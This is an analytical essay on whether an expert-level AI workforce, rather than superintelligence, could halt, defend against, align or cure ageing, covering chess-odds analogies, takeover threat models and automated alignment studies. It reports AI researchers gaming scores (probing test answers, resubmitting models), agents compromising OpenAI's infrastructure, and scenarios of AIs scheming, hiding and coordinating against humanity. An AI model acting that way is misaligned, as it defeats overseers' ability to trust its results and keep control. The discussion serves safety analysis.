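Ten years might be enough for researchers to learn how to make superintelligence safe, and the halt could then end. Scher and colleagues plan for decades because nobody knows how long that will take. If researchers never learn how, the halt has to be permanent, and an ordinary computer may eventually be enough to build superintelligence. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence doesn't require a data centre in principle. Inspectors would then have to monitor every computer in the world, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. An AI workforce could do this monitoring. It would not need to think better than the people and machines it watched, but it would have to watch every one of them without fail.

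## Does defence against an existing superintelligence require another?

If prevention fails, people may have to defend themselves against a superintelligence that already exists. How capable the defender must be then depends on the opponent and can rise as the opponent improves, whereas the strength a bridge needs to carry a forty-ton lorry stays the same. An AI workforce at any fixed level of capability could therefore be good enough now and too weak later.

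The defender doesn't have to be as intelligent as the attacker if it has enough of something else, such as computers, weapons, allies or time to prepare. Kasparov's narrow win over the World Team is some evidence of this. Handicap chess measures more exactly how much of one advantage makes up for a lack of another.

### How much skill is a chess piece worth?

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. A master has a rating of about 2200, a grandmaster usually 2500 or more, and the best player in the world about 2850. If a player rated *R* meets an opponent rated *Q*, the player's expected score per game is

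*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*Q* − *R*)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Only the gap matters, so if both players improve by 500 points, neither gains anything.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested what happens when the stronger side starts with fewer pieces. With a rating of about 1100 against 3549 for the engine Stockfish 14, titotal had an expected score of about one in 1.3 million with equal pieces. But Stockfish lost nine games out of ten when it started without its queen, and about half when it started without its bishops. When Stockfish started without one rook, titotal needed about 50 games to get a win.

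These results make material look more valuable than it is, because Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply, and so sets few traps for a player likely to fall into them. The developers of another engine, Leela, have trained versions of it for handicap games against a program that imitates strong human players. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a person now needs to be close to International Master strength, a rating of about 2400, to break even in fast games against Leela without its queen.

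Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs these bots on his home computers, reported several of the results below in two forum threads from 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* and *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. The other results come from the Jerusalem tournament, Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). In blitz, each player gets about three minutes plus a second or two per move.

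| Leela starts without | Human side | Speed | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Joel Benjamin | Slow | 44% of 8 games |
| A knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes | 83% of 18 |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 88% of 16 |
| A knight | Fabiano Caruana | Blitz | 94% of 9 |
| A rook | 17 players, average rating 2166 | Slow | 71% of 31 |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 68% of 14 |
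| Its queen (human without a knight) | Jeffery Xiong | Blitz | 41% of 34 |

Time to think helps a chess player much as an extra piece does. Caruana was the world number two when he lost to Leela 8.5 to 0.5. Benjamin, a lower-rated grandmaster, won his match because he had hours to think, while Leela spent a second or two on each move. The Jerusalem report estimates that a human gains about 600 rating points by playing slow games instead of blitz when Leela starts without a rook.

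An extra piece is also worth more to a stronger player. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, values an extra knight at around 1,000 rating points for an International Master, about 600 for a player rated 1800 and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. If the same holds outside chess, an AI workforce would get far more out of a given stock of computers and factories than people could alone.

More calculation doesn't always help the stronger side. Kaufman found that Leela played worse at knight odds when it searched too far ahead. A deep search rates every move as lost, so the engine picks the one that would hold out longest against a perfect opponent. A shallower search doesn't rule out moves that a human is likely to answer badly. Leela's advantage comes partly from a good model of its opponents' mistakes.

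With a big enough handicap, almost anyone can win. A commenter under *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess beat Leela on about the ninth attempt when it started without its bishops and knights. According to the post, Leela's public statistics probably overstate its strength, because people who start winning move on to harder games and many players copy its fast pace.

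However, the handicap needed for a fair match has changed quickly. An older engine, Komodo Dragon, won only 3 of its 21 official games against grandmasters at knight odds. Leela won 14 of 18 against Lenderman in 2024. Anyone who concluded from Komodo's results that a knight was a safe lead would have been wrong within a few years.

### Where chess stops being a guide

In chess both players see the whole board, the rules never change and no piece changes sides, whereas opponents outside chess can keep secrets, win over allies and invent things. A medieval garrison that had never heard of cannon could count the enemy's ladders but could not have known that its walls were too thin. titotal accepts that these differences favour the more intelligent side.

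The attacker may also choose when the contest starts. In the LessWrong discussion of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, one commenter pointed out that a clever party with few resources would cooperate, hide and build up its strength rather than fight at a disadvantage. The defenders' lead would then help only if they discovered the danger early. Another commenter noted that chess players take turns, while a fast AI could make a thousand moves in the time a person needs for one. Unlike Benjamin, who had far more time than Leela, a human government would have far less time than a superintelligence, though an AI workforce would remove much of that disadvantage.

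Other differences from chess favour the defender. titotal notes that a rogue AI discovered early could face all the world's armies while still depending on people for its electricity, a much bigger handicap than playing without a queen. Luck matters more than in chess, and a better thinker may need many rounds before its advantage shows. Some contests are too simple for intelligence to decide. Anyone can learn to draw at noughts and crosses, even against AIXI, the theoretical ideal learner. One commenter thought that the real world was at the opposite extreme and that people play it like a four-year-old on a third game of chess. Nobody has measured how much greater intelligence helps in the real world, and much of the disagreement about superintelligence is over this question.

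A defender also needs better than even odds. Suppose its resources are worth *H* rating points and the attacker's lead in intelligence is worth *G*. Ignoring draws, the formula gives the defender a chance of 1/(1 + 10^((*G* − *H*)/400)). The contest is even when *H* equals *G*. For a 99 percent chance of surviving one attack, *H* must exceed *G* by about 800 points. Even then, the chance of surviving a hundred independent attacks is only 37 percent, and raising it to 99 percent takes a margin of about 1,600 points. These figures are too pessimistic if a failed attack exposes the attacker and lets the defender shut it down.

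### Can numbers replace superintelligence?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to dominate the world, and the lead required depends on the time and place. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. People often assume that only a superintelligence could get such an advantage over modern states.

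Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that human-level AI could defeat humanity by sheer numbers. His essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, starts from an estimate of the computing power needed to train and run the first AI that can do any job a person can do from a computer. Training takes far more computing power than running, so whoever trained the system could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and multiply into the billions. Karnofsky thinks that if they all worked together against humanity, they could gather enough resources to win without being any smarter than people.

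The estimate is rough, but the copies would outnumber those armed forces even if each needed a hundred times as much computing power as Karnofsky assumes. The assumption that the copies would coordinate is more doubtful. Several hundred million people with a common grievance rarely act together, although copies of a single model might do so more easily.

An attacker can do terrible harm without winning. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) defines a *major strategic advantage* as a position strong enough to threaten human society with catastrophe, and he counts ten million deaths as a catastrophe. An AI could reach that position with a few dangerous abilities, even if it were mediocre at everything else. He points out that people with ordinary human intelligence can already start a world war if they control a nuclear arsenal.

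The defender's task depends on which of these two kinds of advantage the attacker seeks. An attacker may fail to achieve world domination if some well-armed countries hold out. But to deny it a major advantage, the defenders have to stop every attack that could kill millions, including attacks by AIs much weaker than themselves. Even a superintelligent defender might fail at that, because it could act too late to stop a less intelligent attacker.

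### A world defended by many AIs

Karnofsky considers the objection to his argument that many companies and governments will have AI, so any group of AIs that attacked would meet others defending. He calls this a reasonable reply to many frightening stories about AI, but thinks it fails if the AIs share goals that people don't and are willing to coordinate. The relevant comparison is then between all AIs and humanity, in both number and resources.

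The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many AIs would change sides. Suppose ten developers each run a tenth of the world's AIs. If one developer's AIs turn against people and the rest stay loyal, the defenders outnumber the attackers nine to one. But if eight of the developers use the same underlying model, a single fault could turn four-fifths of the world's AIs against people. A society that relies on AIs to defend it against other AIs has reason to avoid basing them all on the same model.

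The argument about numbers also applies to defence. If hundreds of millions of human-level AIs could overpower humanity, an equal number of expert-level AIs on humanity's side would be a formidable defence. titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI that people can control might beat a much more intelligent rogue AI. But a superintelligence can also copy itself. The defenders would outnumber its copies only while they controlled most of the world's computing power, or while each copy used far more of it than an expert-level AI.

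### Is it easier to defend than to attack?

The best recent evidence comes from software security, where attackers and defenders already use AI. Many people expect attackers to gain the advantage. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the usual reason, which is that a defender has to close every gap while an attacker needs to find only one.

AI has made fixing security flaws much faster. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's systems found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Once everybody installs a repair, no attacker, however intelligent, can use that flaw again.

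Direct contests between AI agents have been fairly even. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 of them, in which defenders repaired 54.3 percent of the flaws and attackers gained a first foothold through 28.3 percent. These figures measure different things, so the gap between them is weak evidence of who was winning. When a successful defence required keeping systems running and preventing every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The paper also reports that a small model, which a company can run on its own machines, defended as well as a leading one. Extra intelligence therefore added little to the defence in that setting, although none of the attackers was close to superintelligent.

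The balance also depends on the slowest part of the defence. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attackers who multiply while defenders search for flaws and repair them. In one version, defenders stay in control only if their rates of finding and repairing flaws both exceed the attackers' growth rate. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers grow by 10 percent a week, and the defenders' rates are 15 percent for finding flaws and 20 percent for repairing them. If AI triples the rates of attack and repair but raises the rate of finding only to 25 percent, defenders lose control because attackers now grow by 30 percent. In the paper's own numerical example, defenders also lose control because they repair flaws quickly but find too few.

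Human work is often the slowest part of defence. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes AI-written reports of nonexistent flaws, which take seconds to produce but can take experts days to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that hospitals and power companies can't easily adopt AI tools that nobody has certified as reliable, a constraint attackers don't face. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks AI can be a net gain for security if defenders adopt it at least as fast as attackers do, but the paper warns that poorly funded organisations with old systems will struggle to keep up. More AI workers would help with most of these problems, and none of them obviously requires a superintelligence.

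Some defences can work however intelligent the attacker is. If a mathematical proof shows that a program never reveals a password, a superintelligence can't make that program reveal it, just as it can't beat a careful player at noughts and crosses. An AI workforce could write such proofs. But the computer running the program might not behave as the proof assumes, or a person who knows the password might give it away. Physical defences also rarely come with proofs.

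### What a second superintelligence would add

An AI workforce might well be enough to defend against a superintelligence that people discover while it still runs in a few known data centres. The defenders would have far more resources and a simple aim, to switch it off. If the superintelligence had secretly gathered resources equal to theirs, its better judgement would give it the advantage, and defence would probably require another superintelligence. The second superintelligence could look for moves that no expert would think of, but the defenders would need to have it before the attack began.

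A second superintelligence could also make an attack more likely. Sotala describes AIs that could each win if they prepared for long enough, but that could be overtaken while they wait. Each then has a reason to attack early, even if it will probably lose. If the two would rather bargain with each other than serve people, the defenders face two threats instead of one. A second superintelligence is therefore a defence only if its makers have good reason to trust it.

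## Does making superintelligence safe require superhuman researchers?

Trusting a superintelligence depends on alignment research, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. If only a superintelligence could do this work, nobody could deliberately make the first one safe, because there would be no earlier one to help. So it matters whether something weaker could do it, such as an AI workforce, or AI somewhat better than the best human researchers but well short of superintelligence.

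### OpenAI's plan and what became of it

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. According to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on a vast scale and use it to align more capable systems. Since people struggle to judge work on very hard tasks, other AI systems would help them evaluate it. The team would also train some models to misbehave on purpose, to test whether its methods detected the misbehavior. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

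The company disbanded the team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that it never got close to that share and that executives repeatedly turned down its requests for more. The team had not yet built its automated researcher, so its failure provides little evidence about whether the idea works.

OpenAI now has a similar plan without the special team. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI expects such a system could also work on alignment. In mid-August, its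 research staff used 3.1 working days of AI effort for every day of human work. But people still set the priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

### Too hard, too late or impossible to check

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines whether this kind of plan could succeed. His goal is AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building such an AI can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, since a safe superintelligence could do the research too. He thinks it is probably much easier.

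Carlsmith sets three conditions. People must be able to evaluate the research. The AI must not be *scheming* (secretly working against them to gain power), unless they can get good research out of it anyway. And developers must provide enough time, data, staff and computing power. He thinks there is "a real shot" at meeting all three but that failure on any of them is plausible.

The opposing argument, which resembles Yudkowsky's case against weak pivotal acts, is that making a superintelligence safe takes insight that human-level minds won't reach in time, and that any AI able to supply it would already be too dangerous to use. This combines three claims with different implications. If the problem is too hard for any number of experts, it does require better minds. If there is too little time, developers could slow down. If nobody can check a proposed solution, better researchers might make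 things worse, because their work would be even harder to follow.

### Is the problem too hard for experts?

Some people compare superintelligence to a rocket, which involves such extreme forces that engineers have to understand every part. Carlsmith agrees that building a superintelligence safely takes deep understanding, but replies that people learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors with experiments and mathematics, which alignment researchers can also use.

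The comparison is encouraging about how much human-level minds can understand, but engineers could watch early rockets explode and try again. In the overview of his essays, Carlsmith describes the core problem as getting an AI to behave well the first time it has a real chance to go rogue, after training only in situations where it had none. That makes mistakes much more dangerous, but it doesn't show that experts can't solve the problem.

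Whether AI that can help make superintelligence safe would already be dangerous depends on what other precautions people take. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to be extremely useful for safety but can't overcome people's countermeasures and take over the world. Events in 2026 gave some support to both sides. AI systems proved theorems that human experts had failed to prove, and no system took over the world. But OpenAI discovered in July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and temporarily shut down part of its training system.

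Carlsmith has also met people who believe that any AI able to do serious science would scheme. The mathematical results of 2026 would refute this if someone could show that none of the systems behind them was scheming, but that is hard to show.

### What AI researchers have achieved

Two studies from 2026 tested AI on alignment problems with measurable results. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a small version of the problem people would face with a superintelligence. The copies had to train a strong model using only the often mistaken labels of a much weaker one. The score was

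(trained model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − weak model's accuracy),

where "best possible" means the strong model's accuracy after training on the correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, though they suspect they applied the method badly.

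*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested a wider range of problems. Teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, leaking private information and *sycophancy* (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Each copy proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods closed part of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). Models trained with these methods also beat the original models on tests the copies had never seen.

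For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The AI teams overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the AI, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an AI researcher cost only about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a human.

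These results suggest that at least some alignment research doesn't require superhuman researchers, although people already knew how to measure the faults involved. A later version of the paper has the more modest title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI did much worse when Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested it on more open-ended research in 2026.

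### Is there too little time?

AI that speeds up alignment research can also speed up research on making AI more capable. One commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suspected that capability research may be easier to automate, because it has objective measures of success, such as revenue, and developers can recover from a failure and try again.

Progress also depends on how long each experiment takes. With half-hour training runs, one AI researcher can do at most 96 in a row in 48 hours. If each run took a week, 96 runs would take almost two years, however fast the AI thought. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder faults to show up only when a model works on its own for days, and they worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability. Better judgement could reduce the number of runs needed, and they suggest training AI to predict which runs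 are worth doing.

A shortage of time is still a poor argument for superhuman researchers, because the deadline is the arrival of superintelligence. Developers bring it closer when they hurry to build better researchers, and they can delay it by building the next system later. Carlsmith considers such restraint extremely important even if AI does the research. OpenAI's experience with its 2023 team also shows that a company can choose to leave safety work short of computing power.

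### Can anyone check the answer?

Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people judge them.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a score improved | Making a model deceive users less often on a standard test |
| "Normal science" | They use experiments, predictions and proofs | Working out what happens inside a model when it refuses a request |
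| "Conceptual research" | They think and argue about it | Deciding whether the evidence shows that a new model is safe |

The studies by Wen and Chen fall mostly in the first row. Even there, the AI looked for ways to cheat. In the April study, some copies worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. The researchers hadn't predicted this or any of the other tricks. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the AI resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

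But Wen and colleagues could understand the methods the AI found, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. A workforce does best under these conditions. Wen and colleagues expect them to change if developers reward AI only for results, because the AI may then find methods that work but that people can't follow.

The task in the last row has no score or proof to check the work against. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without any scheming. Researchers can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to use indirect tests and judge what the results imply. People are often wrong about such questions, and AI trained on their approval learns to produce work that looks right to them. The mistakes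 that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AI can also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI doing the research might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Combining the evidence is difficult as well, because studies often share assumptions. Suppose that a new model has a 50 percent chance of being a schemer. Ten studies examine it, and each would always clear a safe model but would clear a scheming one 30 percent of the time. If the studies are independent and all ten clear the model, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 170,000. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all ten rely on a mistaken assumption that would make them clear any model. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 11, and a thousand more studies based on the same assumption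 would hardly reduce it.

This is a serious problem for an AI workforce because copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. More copies won't help, but a test that doesn't rely on the shared assumption might. If only a superhuman researcher could think of such a test, and people could then check that it worked, the task would require superhuman researchers. If people couldn't check the test, they would have to trust the researcher and would be no better off.

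Carlsmith is more hopeful, because research that people can check may help with research they can't. An AI workforce could run huge numbers of experiments on methods of checking, such as having two AIs debate a claim in front of a human judge. He doubts that such methods would let people check everything. A large team of people with no physics training probably couldn't judge a new paper on string theory, even with AIs debating it for them, and physicists might be equally unable to judge superhuman work. Expert-level work should be much easier for human experts to judge. Bowkis and colleagues reply that existing methods split a question into parts that people can judge, but have no good way to recombine the parts when their errors are related.

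They also disagree about how much conceptual research is necessary. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a safe expert-level AI researcher without major advances that experiments can't test. He expects that getting from there to superintelligence will require more conceptual work, which the AI would help with.

### One generation at a time

An expert-level workforce might not have to align a superintelligence directly. In the stepwise proposal that Bowkis and colleagues analyse, people first confirm that one generation of AI isn't scheming. Copies of that AI then work with human researchers to align a slightly more capable generation and estimate the chance that it is scheming. If the chance is low enough, the new AI helps align the generation after it. At first, people choose the research directions and weigh the evidence. Later, the AI takes over more of that work, and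 people act more like a body that funds research and judges the results.

If every step works, a system just short of superintelligence carries out the last one. Making a superintelligence safe would then require superhuman researchers but not another superintelligence.

Chen and colleagues tested a single step by having Claude Sonnet 5 try to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before it had been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. This is encouraging, but the score came from the same automated audit on which Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score, and the audit covered only the ten known faults. Nobody tested whether the improvement would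 survive extensive further training on other tasks.

The chain could break in several ways. If an early generation is scheming, it could sabotage the research on its successors. The AI and the people might also find no way to align the next generation. That would be the least dangerous failure, because they would know about it and could stop. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about a case in which everyone wrongly believes a step has succeeded, and the misaligned AI then helps judge the next generation. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that early successes could make people complacent about handing over the research.

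Small errors add up over a long chain. If each of 20 steps has an independent 5 percent chance of an undetected failure, the chance that all 20 succeed is 36 percent. Raising it to 90 percent would require cutting the risk to about 0.5 percent per step. Smaller steps should each be easier, but the chain would need more of them.

One failure wouldn't necessarily ruin the whole effort, since a flawed AI that isn't scheming might still do research that exposes the flaw. But later steps could be riskier than early ones. Bowkis and colleagues note that, so far, people can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than themselves, whose bad behaviour is often easy to spot. Once models surpass the best human researchers, people would have to rely increasingly on the judgement of the previous generation of models.

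## Does indefinite life extension require superintelligence?

Ageing is a natural process, and no opponent adapts to counter each new treatment, so an AI workforce that fails this year can try again next year. But experiments on living things are slow, and the people who hope to benefit may die before a treatment works.

### Four goals

"Curing ageing" can mean several things:

1. Curing particular diseases, such as cancer or Alzheimer's.
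2. Slowing ageing, so that all the diseases of old age arrive later.
3. Reaching *longevity escape velocity*, the point at which medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. The phrase comes from Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research on ageing.
4. Removing ageing as a cause of death, so that the risk of dying no longer rises with age.

Curing diseases one at a time adds less to life than most people would guess. Batin, Turchin and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension* (2017), list heart disease, stroke, cancer, chronic lung disease and Alzheimer's as the causes of 59.9 percent of deaths in the United States. They also note that an adult's risk of death doubles about every seven years. Halving everybody's risk would therefore give each person the risk of someone seven years younger, and would add only about seven years of life.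 If medicine prevented a share *c* of deaths at every age, the gain would be roughly

*G* = 7 × log₂(1/(1 − *c*)) years.

| Share of deaths prevented at every age | Years of life gained |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7 |
| 60% (about the share from the five causes above) | 9 |
| 90% | 23 |
| 99% | 47 |

The gains are small because a man who survives a heart attack at 85 still has 85-year-old kidneys, lungs and arteries, and something else soon kills him.

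Slowing ageing does more. If a drug halved the rate of ageing from age 30, so that the risk of death doubled every fourteen years instead of every seven, someone who would otherwise die at 80 would live to about 116. They would still grow old, and their risk of death would keep rising.

### Why "indefinite" does not mean immortal

If the risk of death stopped rising altogether, people would have no maximum age, but they would still die. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the yearly risk for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries at 0.05 to 0.08 percent, mostly from accidents and other external causes. When a yearly risk *h* stays constant, the expected remaining life is 1/*h*. Taking 0.07 percent gives

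1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years.

Bostrom uses this figure in a model of when to launch superintelligence. It is an average, and individual lifespans would vary widely. About 7 percent of people would die within the first century and half within 990 years, while 3 percent would live for more than 5,000 years. If everyone in the world had this risk of death, between five and six million people would still die each year, compared with about 62 million now.

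The average depends heavily on the assumed risk of death. Batin and colleagues use the risk for ten-year-old American girls, 0.0084 percent a year. The same formula then gives about 11,900 years, although they report 5,925.

None of the four goals requires living for ever, which would take a yearly risk of death that keeps falling. If that risk started at 0.07 percent and halved every century, the chance of ever dying would be only about 13 percent. Medicine alone could not achieve this, because protection from accidents, violence and disasters would also have to keep improving.

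### Escape velocity without a final cure

Escape velocity requires less of any single treatment than the fourth goal does, although it sounds like the most ambitious of the goals. Suppose a woman has *L* years of remaining life expectancy, and medicine adds *g* years to it for every year that passes. If *g* is below 1, her remaining life expectancy reaches zero after *L*/(1 − *g*) years. For *L* = 20, the results are as follows:

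| Years added per calendar year | Time until her years run out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 years |
| 0.35 | 31 years |
| 0.5 | 40 years |
| 0.9 | 200 years |
| 1 or more | Never |

The second row uses the average pace of the twentieth century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75. This overstates medicine's record with older people, since much of that rise came from saving children. The table also shows only averages, and some people would still die whatever the value of *g*.

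Each treatment only has to keep the patient alive and reasonably healthy until the next one is ready, so no final cure is needed. Suppose that each treatment adds ten years of life but takes twelve years to develop and test. A research group that works on one treatment at a time would add ten years of life every twelve years, which is slightly too slow to keep the patient alive indefinitely. Three such groups that finish four years apart would add ten years every four years, which is more than fast enough.

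This favours an AI workforce, which can run many projects at once. But each new treatment has to repair damage that the earlier ones didn't, and the easy repairs will probably come first. If the tenth treatment is far harder to find than the first, adding more groups may not keep *g* above 1.

### The case that expert-level AI is enough

The best-known argument that an AI workforce could do most of this is Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He stresses that he means a "virtual biologist" rather than a tool for analysing data. It would invent methods and plan experiments for others to carry out, as a senior scientist does with graduate students.

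He extrapolates future lifespans from history. The website AI for Less Suffering quotes his remark that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, so doubling it again to 150 would be "on trend". This is the weakest part of his case. The trend is little evidence of whether a second doubling will happen, because the first came from more people reaching old age and another would require changing old age itself.

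He is more persuasive about clinical trials. Trials are slow partly because of bureaucracy, but he thinks much of the delay comes from having to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. He notes that the average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects. Standard statistics support his argument. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit, a trial needs about 16/*d*² patients in each group, where *d* is the size of the benefit compared with the normal variation between patients. A trial of a weak drug (*d* = 0.1) therefore needs about 1,600 patients per group, while a trial of a very strong one (*d* = 1) needs about 16.

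Amodei's example of fast medical progress is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. He thinks two months would have been enough. But those vaccines drew on many years of earlier research, and the virus was spreading so fast that researchers could count infections in the trials within months. Researchers can't measure the effects of a drug against ageing that quickly. Amodei partly accepts this when he says that developing such drugs will require a faster way to learn from each attempt.

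How long a trial of an anti-ageing treatment would take depends on what the treatment does. Suppose a trial has 2,000 80-year-olds in each group, and their risk of dying without treatment starts at a rate of 5 percent a year and rises steadily, doubling every seven years. A treatment that immediately halved this risk would show a clear benefit after one year, with about 52 deaths instead of 102. A treatment that stopped ageing completely but repaired nothing would have almost no detectable effect after a year, and would take about five years to give an equally clear result, with roughly 442 deaths instead of 553. In healthy 30-year-olds, who rarely die, either trial would take far longer. Treatments that rejuvenate old people are therefore both more valuable and quicker to test than treatments that only halt decline.

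Batin and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Amodei's by asking what each level of AI would add.

| Level of AI | Main contributions to longer life |
|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Finding combinations of life-extending drugs, measuring how fast a person is ageing, tailoring treatment to the patient |
| Human-level AI | Personal AI doctors that adjust treatment daily, automated scientists, cheaper trials through home monitoring, implants |
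| Superintelligence | Microscopic machines that replace living cells, copying minds into computers |

They expect narrow AI to slow ageing dramatically, and they think people might reach escape velocity before superintelligence exists. Only reducing the risk of death to nearly zero appears in the last row of their table, the one for superintelligence. They base that row on futurists' forecasts, and they acknowledge that superintelligence is "by definition unpredictable". The table is therefore better evidence of what weaker AI could do than of what only a superintelligence could do.

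Some of the work in the first row has begun. Wilczok (2025) reviews the use of deep learning and generative AI to find drugs that slow ageing and to build "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from measurements such as blood tests. But nine years after Batin and colleagues wrote, no drug has been shown to lengthen human life by slowing ageing, so their expectations for narrow AI look too optimistic so far, or at least too early.

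### The case that it takes much more

The main reason to think that even enormous numbers of experts would fail is the complexity of the body. Biologists don't fully understand even the simplest cells. Batin and colleagues describe a synthetic bacterium with only 473 genes, whose makers didn't fully understand what 149 of them did. A human cell has about forty times as many genes, and a body has hundreds of cell types that affect one another. Amodei, who worked in the field, complains that it is always hard to isolate the effect of interest from "the other 10,000 confounding things".

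This complexity causes side effects, because most processes in the body do more than one thing. Cell division heals wounds but also lets tumours grow, so a drug that promotes it may do both. Treatments can also interfere with each other. Batin and colleagues point out that some life-extending drugs work worse in combination than alone.

The number of combinations grows quickly as drugs are added. Ten drugs can be combined in 1,024 ways, counting the option of giving none, and 20 drugs in more than a million. If each of the 20 can also be given at three different doses, there are about a trillion combinations, which is more than any workforce could test on animals. Finding a combination that works would require superintelligence if a superintelligence could identify the few worth trying and experts could not.

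Whether experts would need to search so widely depends on how drugs interact. Twenty drugs form only 190 pairs, which a large laboratory could test. If experts can mostly predict the effect of a bigger combination from its pairs, they can find good combinations with a few hundred experiments. If three or more drugs often interact in ways that can't be predicted from the pairs, the search becomes far harder. Batin and colleagues suggest training a neural network to pick out promising combinations, as AlphaGo picks out promising moves. An AI workforce could build and use a narrow system like that.

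The body's complexity also matters less for repairing it than for explaining it. A mechanic can keep a hundred-year-old car running by replacing worn parts, without knowing the chemistry of rust. De Grey's research programme similarly aims to repair the damage of ageing rather than redesign the processes that cause it. Medical treatments have often worked before anyone understood why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

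The brain is the hardest case for this approach. Surgeons can replace a hip, a kidney or the lens of an eye, but replacing the brain would destroy the patient's memories and personality. Treatment would have to preserve these while repairing the brain's cells in place or gradually adding new ones. If any part of ageing is too hard for experts to solve, it will probably be the ageing of the brain.

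### Are data and trials the real bottleneck?

Sceptics of both Amodei's forecast and the bolder claims for superintelligence argue that progress in biology is limited by a lack of data and feedback rather than intelligence. Language models succeeded because they could learn from billions of examples of text. No comparably large and detailed dataset exists on how human bodies age and respond to treatment, and privacy laws would make it hard to assemble one. Feedback is an even bigger problem, because a treatment's harms may take decades to appear, whereas a user can tell at once whether a chatbot's answer is any good. On this view, even a superintelligence would make slow progress, and money for building one would do more good if spent directly on ageing research.

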